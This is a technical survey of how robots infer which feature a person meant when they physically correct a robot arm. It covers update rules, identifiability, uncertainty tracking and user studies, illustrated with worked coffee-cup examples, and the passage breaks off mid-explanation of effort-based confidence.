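# Working out which feature a human correction was about

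## What a correction says and what it leaves open

In learning from corrections, a person corrects what a machine did or was about to do, and a learning system infers from the correction what the person wants. The correction may be a push on a robot arm, an edit to a draft or a criticism of an action. The person does not have to write down an objective or perform the whole task. But corrections are ambiguous, because almost any correction alters several things at once and the person usually meant to change only some of them.

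A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop on a raised stand. A person sitting nearby thinks the cup is too high and pulls the arm down towards the table. The person means to change only the cup's height, but the pull also tips the cup a little and, because the laptop stands high, the lower path takes the cup further away from it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the same accidental tilt. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person dragging an arm away from a laptop, which also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the drag.

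### Features, weights and rewards

A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour or of a scene that a person might care about, such as how close the cup is to the table. The intended feature is the one the person meant to change. A spurious correlate is one that changed along with it in the data but that the person did not care about. Here closeness to the table is the intended feature and distance from the laptop is a spurious correlate. The tilt is an odder case, because most people do care about the tilt of a cup of coffee and would rather it had not changed.

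Suppose the trip lasts ten time steps and each feature scores between 0 and 1 at every step. The feature count, written Φ, is the sum of a feature's scores along the path. In this invented example, the robot's planned path has counts of 3 for closeness to the table, 0 for tilt and 4 for distance from the laptop. After the pull, the counts are 5, 1 and 6.

The person's wishes go into a second list of numbers, the reward weights θ, which say how much each feature counts and in which direction. The reward of a path is each count times its weight, summed:

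R = θ · Φ = θ(table) × Φ(table) + θ(tilt) × Φ(tilt) + θ(laptop) × Φ(laptop)

If a person only wants the cup low, the weights are (1, 0, 0), and the pull raises the reward from 3 to 5. The robot has the counts but not the weights θ, so it learns by estimating θ.

The linear form cannot represent a wish such as "keep away from the laptop, but only when the cup is open" unless someone adds a feature for that combination. The scores also need comparable scales, or a feature with large numbers would outweigh the rest, so Losey and colleagues normalise all features to the same sensitivity.

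### What one pull is evidence for

The person could have left the robot alone and pulled instead, so the pull is a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many kinds of human feedback as choices and connect them to rewards through the noisily rational model. It assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones, with a parameter β for how reliably they do so. With two options, the formula is:

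P(corrected path) = exp(β × R(corrected)) / [exp(β × R(corrected)) + exp(β × R(planned))]

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the better option. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this two-option formula for corrections. Applied to the coffee cup with β = 1, it gives:

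| What the person might want | θ (table, tilt, laptop) | Reward, planned path | Reward, corrected path | Probability of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup low | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Cup far from the laptop | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Cup low and upright | (1, −1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Cup tilted | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Cup high | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | −5 | 0.12 |

If all five start at 20%, Bayes' rule takes the first two to 26%, the next two to 22% and the last to 4%. So one pull nearly rules out that the person wants the cup high, but it settles very little else. It cannot show whether the correction was about the table or the laptop. The formula also ranks a person who wants the cup low and upright, surely the most plausible of the five, below one who wants it low and does not mind spills, because it treats the accidental tilt as deliberate.

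A more reliable person would not help much. At β = 10, the first four rows are effectively tied, each with a probability above 0.999. In the limit, as Larian and colleagues note, each correction reduces to a single inequality, θ · ΔΦ ≥ 0, where ΔΦ is the change in the feature counts. Jeon and colleagues picture a comparison between two paths as a cut that removes half of the possible weights. All the remaining weights fit equally well. A hard cut can also remove the person's true weights. For example, someone who minds tilt three times as much as height has weights (1, −3, 0), for which the pull lowers the reward from 3 to 2. The inequality rules out these weights, even though the person may have them and have pulled clumsily.

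The inequality also doesn't imply that the corrected path is the person's ideal. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections from 120 users and made only the weaker assumption that people prefer the corrected motion to the motion it replaced. In the coffee scene, the ideal is presumably a low cup held level, which the pull did not produce.

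A correction is stronger evidence if the person had more options. Jeon and colleagues model a physical correction as a choice among all the pushes the person could have made. Suppose the person in the example could also have pushed sideways, which leaves height and tilt alone and raises the laptop count from 4 to 8. A person who cares only about the laptop would then choose the downward pull with probability 0.12, since the sideways push serves them better. For a person who cares only about the table, the probability is 0.79. The downward pull, which was equally likely from either person before, is now more than six times as likely to come from the one who cares about the table. But this gain depends on which pushes the person considered and could physically manage. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes this set of options, and that getting it wrong can make the inferred reward worse.

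### When two features always move together

Having more possible corrections doesn't help if none of them separates the features. Suppose that in this room every possible correction that brings the cup 2 points closer to the table also takes it 2 points further from the laptop. Leaving tilt aside, the change in reward is 2 × θ(table) + 2 × θ(laptop), so only the sum of the two weights matters. Weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all give a change of 2 and a probability of 0.88 for the correction. So do weights of (3, −2), which describe a person who wants the cup *near* the laptop. All four would still fit equally well after a hundred more corrections of the same kind, so the weights a system ends up with depend on its starting guess and its learning rule.

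Now someone moves the laptop from its stand to the table. The low path is still 2 points closer to the table than the high path, but it is also 2 points closer to the laptop. Four pairs of weights that could not be distinguished by any correction in the first room now lead to different behaviour. The formula gives the low path a probability of 0.88 with weights of (1, 0), 0.12 with (0, 1), 0.5 with (0.5, 0.5), and almost 1 with (3, −2).

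This is the identifiability problem, in which no amount of data determines the weights. It affects complete demonstrations too. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) calls reward learning "fundamentally ill-posed" and describes a single demonstration that fits a preference for staying close to the human, avoiding the laptop, doing both, or taking curved paths.

Larian and colleagues proved a general version. If paths in a second environment can differ in their feature counts in a direction that paths in the first cannot, then even unlimited, error-free feedback in the first environment fails to rule out some wrong weights that feedback in the second would rule out. In the room with the stand, the missing direction is "closer to the table and closer to the laptop". They also tested the remedy in simulated grid worlds, where a simulated teacher picked environments that offered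 new constraints. With corrections from about seven environments on average, the learned reward produced optimal behaviour in layouts the teacher had never used. The same amount of feedback, spread at random over environments, left errors. The simulated teacher knew the true weights, which would be difficult for a person, so the experiment is better evidence of the value of varied scenes than of what people would achieve unaided.

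Testing can miss such a mistake, as it did with a simulated feeding robot. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a reward on 52,326 synthetic preferences between pairs of paths, using the same two-option formula. In most of the paths, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. On that approach, the absolute distance between spoon and mouth matches the signed difference between their positions. If the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows but the signed difference keeps falling. The learned reward picked up the signed difference. It predicted 97.6% of unseen preferences correctly, yet a robot trained on it moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. That robot succeeded in 60% of trials, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. The preference test could not reveal the error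 because most of the test paths also approached from the front.

### Rewards, policies and new situations

A system can also learn without a reward. Behavioural cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations, to predict what an expert would do. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, point out that spurious correlates do no harm in supervised learning while new data resemble the training data, because the correlation still holds. Spurious correlates become harmful when the policy's own actions change the situations it meets, as with a driving policy that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is already lit.

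A cloned policy would learn roughly to move down at that point on that path from the coffee scene. A reward is useful beyond that path because the robot can use it to plan new ones. Losey and colleagues give this as the reason for learning a reward, since a robot that a person has corrected to move closer to one table will also move closer to a second.

A wrong guess about which feature mattered generalizes as widely as a right one. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The system may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant that liquids should stay away from anything water can damage. Both rules fit the demonstration, but a robot following the first would take a needless detour around the laptop with a dry book and would carry coffee over a camera.

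### Four sources of error

**Side effects of clumsy corrections.** Robot arms have many joints, and people rarely change only one aspect of the motion when they correct it. Side effects that change the learned weights cause unintended learning. Losey and colleagues isolated this effect by simulating a person who wanted the cup nearer the table but whose pulls also drifted towards their own body. This person had to intervene during 5.24 time steps on average when the robot adjusted every weight, and during 3.56 when it adjusted only the weight of the feature that had changed most. The two rules performed identically with a perfectly precise simulated person, so the extra interventions came from the clumsiness.

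A correction may be about a feature the robot does not represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who wants cups kept near the table and a robot with no feature for distance to the table. In their method, the robot estimates how well any available set of weights explains the correction, and learns less when none explains it well. This method has trouble with the coffee scene, because distance from the laptop still gives the pull a probability of 0.88 when the table is missing from the robot's list of features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain the input fairly well with the wrong features, and that only more input, of more varied kinds, will expose the gap.

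**Features that never varied independently.** The system has the right feature on its list and the person may be precise, but a correction can still be ambiguous if two features always vary together in the scene. Ngui and colleagues put a cup beside a laptop and supplied example motions of an arm that should avoid only the laptop. All of their models marked the area around both objects as one to be avoided. When the examples moved the laptop instead of the arm, one model came close to the right answer. The researchers generated the examples themselves and ran no user study, so it is unclear whether people would think to move the laptop.

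**Features the person did not attend to.** Someone busy keeping a cup upright may let its distance from the laptop vary, even though they care about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by multiplying each feature's weight, θ, by its own β, which represents how consistently the person attended to that feature. If the product is near zero, the person may be indifferent to the feature (θ near 0) or may have neglected it this time (β near 0), and the demonstrations look the same either way. The robot therefore names the feature it is uncertain about and asks the person for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

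## From a push on a robot arm to a guess about the intended feature

Robot arms that share a space with people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm behaves as if springs and dampers tied it to its planned path. It yields when a person pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. A person who thinks the arm is carrying a mug too high therefore has to hold it down for the rest of the trip.

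*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should change its plan instead. The robot has already planned the best path for its current reward weights, so if a person pushes it off that path, the weights are probably wrong, and the push is evidence about what they should be. In 2018 the same group added a rule for guessing which single feature the person meant, in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. The rule is needed because real users do not make corrections that "isolate exactly what the robot was doing wrong", according to the abstract, which appears in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The 2021 journal article by Losey and colleagues covers both rules and the experiments behind them.

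### A push as evidence about hidden weights

Bajcsy and colleagues describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can measure its own joint positions and velocities but not the person's weights θ. Each push is an observation that gives evidence about θ, because under the noisily rational model a person is more likely to make a push the better the rest of the task could go after it. The reward also includes a penalty for the person's effort, which builds in the assumption that people push no harder than they need to.

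Solving this model exactly would take far too long for an arm that has to respond while someone is holding it, so the researchers made three approximations. The robot plans as if it will know θ at the next time step, so it never moves just to learn more about θ. It compares whole paths instead of working out the long-run value of every possible push. It keeps a single best estimate of θ rather than a probability for every possible set of weights. This last approximation matters most for ambiguous corrections, because the robot has no record of the other weights that fitted the push equally well.

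Losey and colleagues measured how much the approximations worsened performance in a simulation with one unknown weight. Regret, the reward lost relative to the ideal path, was 0.62 on a normalised scale for the fast method and 0.55 for a slower one that kept probabilities over two possible values of the weight. The difference is small, but with only one unknown weight the robot had no second feature to confuse with the first.

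### Spreading the push along the path

A push happens at one moment, but feature counts belong to a whole path. The robot therefore has to guess what path the person had in mind. It does so by bending its planned path, ξ_r, into an intended trajectory, ξ_h:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h lists the person's force at every time step, which is zero except at the moment of the push. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A determines how the bend spreads to earlier and later points. The formula comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018) derives the same kind of bend by choosing the path closest to the old one among all paths that keep the old start and end and pass through the corrected point. The matrix A defines what "closest" means.

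Suppose a path has seven points, all 30 cm above the table, and a person pushes the fourth one down to 15 cm. If closeness depends only on how far each point moves, the smallest change moves only that point, and the heights become 30, 30, 30, 15, 30, 30, 30. Nobody wants a cup to make that dip. If closeness depends instead on how much the steps between neighbouring points change, which limits sudden changes in velocity, the heights become 30, 25, 20, 15, 20, 25, 30.

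The second path is more plausible, but it is also much stronger evidence because it lowers the cup by 45 cm, summed over the points, while the first lowers it by 15 cm. The designer's choice of A can therefore triple the apparent change in a feature without the person doing anything differently. The 2017 paper describes a version of A based on acceleration, and the 2021 account describes one based on velocity. Bajcsy and colleagues hoped to learn the choice of A from data in future.

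The formula also spreads side effects along the path. Each point on a planned path gives the positions of all the arm's joints, so if the person's hand also tips the cup at the fourth point, the formula tips it at the neighbouring points as well. The "intended" trajectory therefore includes changes the person did not intend, and the robot has to deal with them when it updates the weights.

### Updating every weight

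The robot now compares the feature counts of the two paths. Writing ΔΦ for the difference Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r), the probability of the intended trajectory is approximately:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ · ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The first term is the improvement in reward, and the second penalises large changes to the path, which stand in for the person's effort. The exact formula would also divide by a sum over every path the person might have wanted. The researchers approximate that sum with Laplace's method, which uses a bell curve around the robot's planned path.

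They also assume that the true weights are probably near the starting weights θ⁰, with a spread set by a constant α. The best estimate after several pushes is then the θ that maximises:

θ · (sum of all ΔΦ so far) − ‖θ − θ⁰‖² / 2α

The effort penalty has dropped out, because it does not depend on θ. The first term would grow without limit if the weights kept increasing in the direction of the corrections, and the second holds them back. Setting the derivative to zero gives the all-at-once rule:

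θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

A feature's weight goes up if its count is higher on the intended trajectory than on the planned one, and down if it is lower. A smaller learning rate α reflects greater confidence in the robot's starting weights. Researchers had already used equivalent updates to learn from improved or demonstrated paths between attempts at a task. Bajcsy and colleagues derived the rule for forces on a robot arm and applied it during the task.

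The all-at-once rule does not depend on how well the current weights already explain a push. If the robot already expected a correction with probability 0.99, a gradient step using the two-option formula from the coffee example, with β = 1, would be only 1% of the full feature difference. The all-at-once rule always moves the weights by α times the full difference, so large corrections can carry them past the right values. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) uses only the direction of a correction, not its size. In its comparison, updates that depended on size sometimes settled on weights other than the true ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that size-dependent updates handle large corrections badly when the path is already nearly right, but also that the wrong weights may have produced the same motion as the true ones, in which case no correction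 could have distinguished them.

After each update, the robot plans the best path for its new weights, and impedance control steers the arm along it. The cycle repeats at every time step, so a pull that lasts a second produces a series of updates. The derivation treats these as independent evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption.

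The robot replans the whole route from its original start, even though it has already covered part of that route. If each new plan began wherever the person was holding the arm, the arm would never resist. The person feels the robot's plan through that resistance, and without it, it would be hard to tell whether the robot needed another correction.

A robot could also skip the weights and adopt the bent path. Losey and O'Malley (2019) developed one method that updates the trajectory directly, in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*. The robot then doesn't have to decide which feature mattered, but it may need more corrections. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot that learned weights kept clear of a laptop after four corrections and followed the desired path by itself. A robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and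 more effort from the simulated person, because each push changed the path only locally.

### Updating one weight

The one-at-a-time rule assumes that the person means to change only one feature at each time step, though they can change a different one later. If people were precise, ΔΦ would have only one nonzero entry. In practice it has several, so the robot has to estimate which feature the person meant to change.

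To do this, it needs to know what a perfect correction of each feature would look like. The planned path is the best one for the current weights. If the weight on feature i went up slightly, a slightly different path would be best, and its feature counts would differ. J_i denotes this shift in the counts per unit of change in weight i. A perfect correction of feature i would change the counts in the direction of J_i, so the rule scores each feature by how well the observed change matches:

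P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

The absolute value is there because the person may want either more or less of the feature. The robot picks the feature with the highest probability.

Calculating J_i while someone is pushing the arm is difficult, because it means working out how the best path would respond to each weight. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing one weight mostly changes that weight's own feature. For three features, J_i for the first becomes (1, 0, 0), and multiplying it by ΔΦ leaves only the change in the first feature. The whole calculation reduces to "update the feature that changed most":

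θ ← θ + α(0, …, ΔΦ_i*, …, 0)

Here i* is the feature with the largest change in either direction.

Comparing which feature changed most only makes sense if the features have comparable scales. Suppose a pull lowers a cup by 10 cm and tilts it by 20°. The tilt is the larger number in degrees, but in radians it is only 0.35, much smaller than the 10 for height. Normalising the features prevents this, but the designer still has to decide what counts as a full-scale change. If a score of 1 means a tilt of 90° instead of 30°, the same accidental tilt counts for a third as much. The designer's choice of ranges therefore partly determines which feature the robot will infer from an ambiguous push.

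The simplified J_i also discards information about which features naturally change together. In an invented scene, lowering a cup also moves it further from a laptop on a stand and from a person's face. A pull changes closeness to the table by 0.3, distance from the laptop by 0.35 and distance from the face by 0.3, so the simplified rule picks the laptop. But if the full J_i were (1, 0.5, 0.5) for the table, (0.5, 1, 0) for the laptop and (0.5, 0, 1) for the face, the scores would be 0.625, 0.5 and 0.45. The robot would then pick the table, because lowering the cup explains all three changes, while moving it away from the laptop explains only two.

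Neither version would settle the opening coffee example, where the pull changed closeness to the table by 2, tilt by 1 and distance from the laptop by 2. The one-at-a-time rule would ignore the accidental tilt, which is an improvement, but the table and the laptop would tie. The rule can filter out side effects that are smaller than the intended change, but not ones that are just as large.

### Two pulls worked through

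Suppose a robot has weights for closeness to the table, keeping the cup upright and distance from the laptop. They start at (0, 0.5, 0), so the robot already knows to keep the cup upright. The person wants it closer to the table as well, and α is 0.5. Two invented pulls give these results:

| Pull | Change in counts (table, upright, laptop) | Weights after all-at-once | Weights after one-at-a-time |
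|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly down, slight tilt | (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.05) | (0.2, 0.5, 0) |
| Slightly down, larger tilt | (0.2, −0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.05) | (0, 0.3, 0) |

With the first pull, both rules raise the table weight by 0.2. All-at-once also reduces the importance of an upright cup and adds a small preference for staying away from the laptop. One-at-a-time leaves the cup and laptop weights unchanged, as the person would want.

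The second pull tilts the cup more than it lowers it, so one-at-a-time picks the wrong feature. It reduces the upright weight by as much as all-at-once does and leaves the table weight unchanged. If the next two pulls changed the counts in the same way, the upright weight would fall to −0.1 under either rule, and the robot would start to prefer a tilted cup. By then the table weight would at least be 0.3 under all-at-once, but still 0 under one-at-a-time.

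In a real session, the robot would replan after each pull, and the person would notice the tilt and correct it. But this would fix the robot's mistake, and the person would still have to teach the robot about the table.

### What happened when people tried it

The experiment in the 2017 paper tested whether learning from pushes was worthwhile. Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-joint JACO2 arm as it carried a cup at a tilt, too high above a table, or over a laptop. For each task, the robot either learned from the pushes or used impedance control alone. With learning, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a path closer to the desired one, all with p < 0.0001. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 with learning and 1.70 without it.

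Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One remarked that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode". More importantly, each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot never had to work out which feature a push was about. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that it would have to do this with more features, and thought it would probably need to gather information actively.

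The simulation of a person whose pulls drifted towards their own body did have two unknown weights. The simulated person corrected the one-at-a-time robot during about a third fewer time steps than the all-at-once robot. The all-at-once robot learned a false preference about the body early in the task, and the person struggled to undo it in the second half. One-at-a-time could do this well only if the drift was usually smaller than the intended movement, so the simulated pulls were probably more like the first pull in the table above than the second.

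Twelve people then tried both rules on the JACO2 arm. Eleven had technical backgrounds and none had used this robot before. In one task, only the table weight was wrong, so the robot carried a cup too high. In the other, the cup weight was also wrong, so the robot held the cup at the wrong angle as well. Losey and colleagues chose the correct weights and showed participants the desired path, which gave them a known answer to measure results against.

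| Measure | Table weight wrong | Table and cup weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Table distance on the final learned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
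| Interaction time and force | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The clearest benefit was fewer wrong updates. Participants also reported less need to undo things the robot had learned by mistake. But one-at-a-time did not reduce the time or force they needed, so the reduction seen in simulation did not carry over to people. The path the arm actually followed was also no better overall. This is less surprising given that the path includes the early part of the task, before the robot had learned much.

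The poor result for table distance is surprising, because the one-at-a-time rule seems designed for correcting one wrong weight. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as the teaching task becomes more complex, but they do not settle on an explanation. The second worked pull points to a possible explanation. Whenever the cup tilts more than it drops, one-at-a-time discards the evidence about the table, while all-at-once uses it. Over a task, the one-at-a-time robot could end up with a better cup weight and a worse table weight, which is the pattern in the study.

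The researchers also told participants about both learning rules and the features the robot could represent, so that they would not have to work this out during the task. They did not tell anyone to correct one feature at a time, but knowing that the robot will use only the largest change gives a person good reason to make cleaner corrections. The results therefore apply to informed teachers using a robot with three easily understood features, one of them path length. Someone at home with a new robot might do worse, and the survey answers could partly reflect what participants had heard about the rules.

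### When people push, and how hard

The method also relies on assumptions about when people intervene. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested some of these assumptions with 60 participants. Each participant supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

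People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and were more likely to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot. The researchers had instead expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its errors, and to correct the incompetent one unnecessarily.

If nobody pushes, ξ_h equals ξ_r and the weights stay as they are, so a missed correction only wastes an opportunity. An unnecessary correction changes weights that may have been right, and neither update rule can discount it. On this evidence, the risk is higher once a robot has become good at its task.

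The study gives more support to the assumption about effort. People who put more physical effort into a correction also tended to make a more precise one, as a trade-off between the two would predict. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) uses effort to judge whether a push was about any known feature. If there was an easier way to make the same change, the person probably meant something else.

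### Keeping track of uncertainty

Both update rules leave the robot with one set of weights and no measure of how sure it should be of them. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give an example of the harm this can do. A person pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop, and the push also moves it away from a nearby table. The robot learns to avoid both, though the person may have wanted it to cross the table. They argue that the robot should be confident that it should avoid the laptop but unsure about the table.

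Their method uses a Kalman filter, a standard technique for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The update looks like the all-at-once rule, with a matrix K in place of the learning rate α:

θ ← θ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The filter also keeps a covariance matrix, P, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. In the simplest case, each weight affects only its own feature and the weights do not drift over time. The gain for a weight is then p / (p + n), where p is the weight's variance and n is the variance of the noise in people's corrections. A correction therefore changes a weight more when that weight is more uncertain.

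This would help with the second worked pull. Suppose n is 1, the robot is unsure about the table and laptop weights (variance 1 each), and it is nearly certain about keeping the cup upright (variance 0.01). The gains for the table, tilt and laptop are then 0.5, 0.01 and 0.5. The same change of (0.2, −0.4, 0.1) takes the weights from (0, 0.5, 0) to about (0.1, 0.496, 0.05). The robot learns something about the table, and its tilt weight barely moves, even though the tilt was the largest change. It still picks up a small false preference about the laptop. The benefit also depends on the robot's confident estimates being correct, since it would resist corrections to a confident mistake just as firmly.

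The full filter also uses how the feature counts of the best path respond to each weight, which the one-at-a-time rule leaves out. A Kalman filter cannot distinguish the weights of two features that always change together either, but the robot records that uncertainty. Losey and O'Malley suggest that when a robot can expect no further corrections, it should plan for the worst case among the plausible weights. In their example, the robot would keep away from the table until someone made clear that crossing it was fine.

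The researchers tested the filter only on simulated people, across 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the robot's starting position. The simulated person moved only the point on the path that was furthest from its ideal position, pushing it towards that position. These corrections broke the filter's assumption of unbiased noise, yet it still learned faster than an all-at-once update with a matched average learning rate. It is still unclear how well the filter handles the side effects of real pushes, since the simulated corrections were much tidier than those a person makes by hand on a seven-jointed arm.

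### Stabilising the updates

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, start from a different problem. A person who pushes too hard can make a robot swing between avoiding an object and approaching it, so that they have to keep correcting it. The researchers ask under what conditions an update is guaranteed to help. Their condition is that the new weights must be closer to the person's true weights θ* than the old ones were:

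‖θ* − θ_new‖² < ‖θ* − θ_old‖²

The same test applies to the worked pulls. If the person's true weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the squared distance starts at 0.25. The first pull reduces it to 0.10 with all-at-once and 0.09 with one-at-a-time. The second pull, also starting from 0.25, reduces it to 0.20 with all-at-once but increases it to 0.29 with one-at-a-time. So updating only one weight is slightly better when the robot picks the right feature, but when it picks the wrong one, the robot ends up further from the true weights than if it had ignored the push.

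A robot cannot check the condition during a task, because θ* is unknown. StROL therefore trains a neural network beforehand on simulated pushes. The designer supplies a list of likely preferences, such as "avoid the pitcher" and "ignore the pitcher", and a model of how imprecisely people push. The network learns a correction term that, when added to the ordinary update, makes the condition hold for as many of the simulated pushes as possible. In effect, the robot interprets an imprecise push as the nearest likely preference.

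In a study with 12 participants and a seven-joint Franka arm, people spent less time correcting the robot with StROL than with one-at-a-time or a method that ignores pushes matching none of the robot's features. The robot's final behaviour was also closer to the target with StROL. With the two older methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections while the robot was still performing badly. Mehta and colleagues also criticise one-at-a-time for slowing learning, since it uses only part of each push. The user study did not include all-at-once.

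Much of StROL's advantage comes from starting with a rough estimate of what people want. Two of the three tasks in the study were among the preferences it was trained on. In simulations of a robot arm where the designer's list was wrong, its results did not differ significantly from those of one-at-a-time or the ordinary update. Mehta and colleagues limit the size of the learned correction because, if it were too strong, a person with an unusual preference might be unable to teach the robot that preference, however clearly they pushed.

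### Later use of the founding method

The early experiments showed that a robot can learn usefully from a push during a task, and that side effects can mislead it. They are weaker evidence for assuming that the feature that changed most is the intended one. Later researchers have kept the comparison between the corrected path and the planned one. StROL starts from this comparison, and Ngui and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still credit the one-at-a-time rule with reducing unintended learning. They see pushes as a good way to express preferences about a robot's speed or posture, but a poor way to show which object in a scene mattered. Other extensions add speech to the push so that the person can name the feature directly.

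Researchers have replaced the fixed list of features, each with one weight, more often than any other part. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score paths without any predefined features. The network learns to score a person's correction higher than slightly altered versions of the same path. Wang and Fitzgerald also learn a nonlinear function from corrections. Such a network can represent preferences the designer never thought of, such as the correct angle for a chair leg. But many different scoring functions would rank a correction above its altered versions, so the robot can still learn the wrong reason for it. There is also no longer a list of named weights where a person could spot the mistake.

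## When the person cares about a feature the robot does not represent

A person pushes a robot arm away because it is passing too close to their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for distance from the table. The push also brings the arm nearer to the table, so the robot learns to carry cups lower. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* opens with this example. Both the all-at-once rule and the one-at-a-time rule would make this mistake, because the robot does not represent the feature the person cares about.

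Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this either. Bayes' rule divides all of the robot's belief among the hypotheses it has, so a hypothesis that explains the push badly still gains belief if the others explain it worse. Bobu and colleagues call the problem hypothesis-space misspecification, meaning that no setting of the robot's weights can represent what the person wants. They argue that a robot should consider whether any of its hypotheses is right, as well as which one is.

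### Estimating β along with the weights

Designers usually fix β, the reliability parameter in the noisily rational model, in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate β, and they call this estimate situational confidence. The robot keeps a joint belief, a probability for every combination of θ and β, and updates it with each new input. If a choice looks poor under every θ, the robot estimates a low β, as if the person had chosen at random. The person probably had not, so a low β is a sign that the robot's features cannot account for the choice.

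Suppose there are three paths, with costs of 0, 1 and 2 under hypothesis A and 1, 0 and 2 under hypothesis B. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The person picks the third path, which is the worst under both hypotheses. The probability of this choice is e⁻⁴ / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.016, at β = 2, and 1/3 at β = 0. If the robot started with even odds on the two values of β, it is now about 95% confident that β = 0. It has learned nothing about θ, because the choice is equally likely under A and B.

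A robot with β fixed at 2 would also have learned nothing here, because the third path costs the same under both hypotheses. The benefit of estimating β appears if the third path costs 3 under B instead of 2:

| Path the person picks | Belief in A, β fixed at 2 | Belief in A, β estimated | Belief that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (costs 0 under A, 1 under B) | 88% | 73% | 40% |
| Third (costs 2 and 2) | 50% | 50% | 95% |
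| Third (costs 2 and 3) | 88% | 51% | 97% |

With β fixed, the robot becomes equally sure of A whether the person picks A's best path or its worst. Estimating β removes nearly all of this false confidence, but it also slows learning from good input. Belief in A reaches only 73% after a choice that fits A perfectly.

The formula depends only on β multiplied by θ, so doubling every weight and halving β would change nothing. Bobu and colleagues therefore keep the length of θ at 1, which makes values of β comparable between hypotheses. When the estimate of β is low, they suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input, or plan for the average cost over its joint belief. At β = 0 the belief about θ does not change, so averaging amounts to ignoring the input.

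### Judging a push by its effort

For complete demonstrations, the robot can work through the joint belief afterwards. Bobu and colleagues used a grid of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, with 1,500 sampled paths standing in for everything the person could have done. That is too slow while someone is holding the arm, so for corrections they estimate β from effort alone:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

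Here u is the person's push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amounts. k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much effort matters.

Suppose the robot represents only a cup's height above the table, and a push has two dimensions. Someone pushes the cup 1 unit down and 3 units sideways. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered it just as much. The squared size of the actual push is 10, and that of the straight push is 1. With λ = 1, β̂ is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. If the person had pushed 1 unit down and only 0.2 sideways, β̂ would be 25. The first push was much larger than it needed to be to lower the cup, so lowering it was probably not the aim.

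The robot then scales the all-at-once update by a number w between 0 and 1, which rises with the probability that a known feature explains the push:

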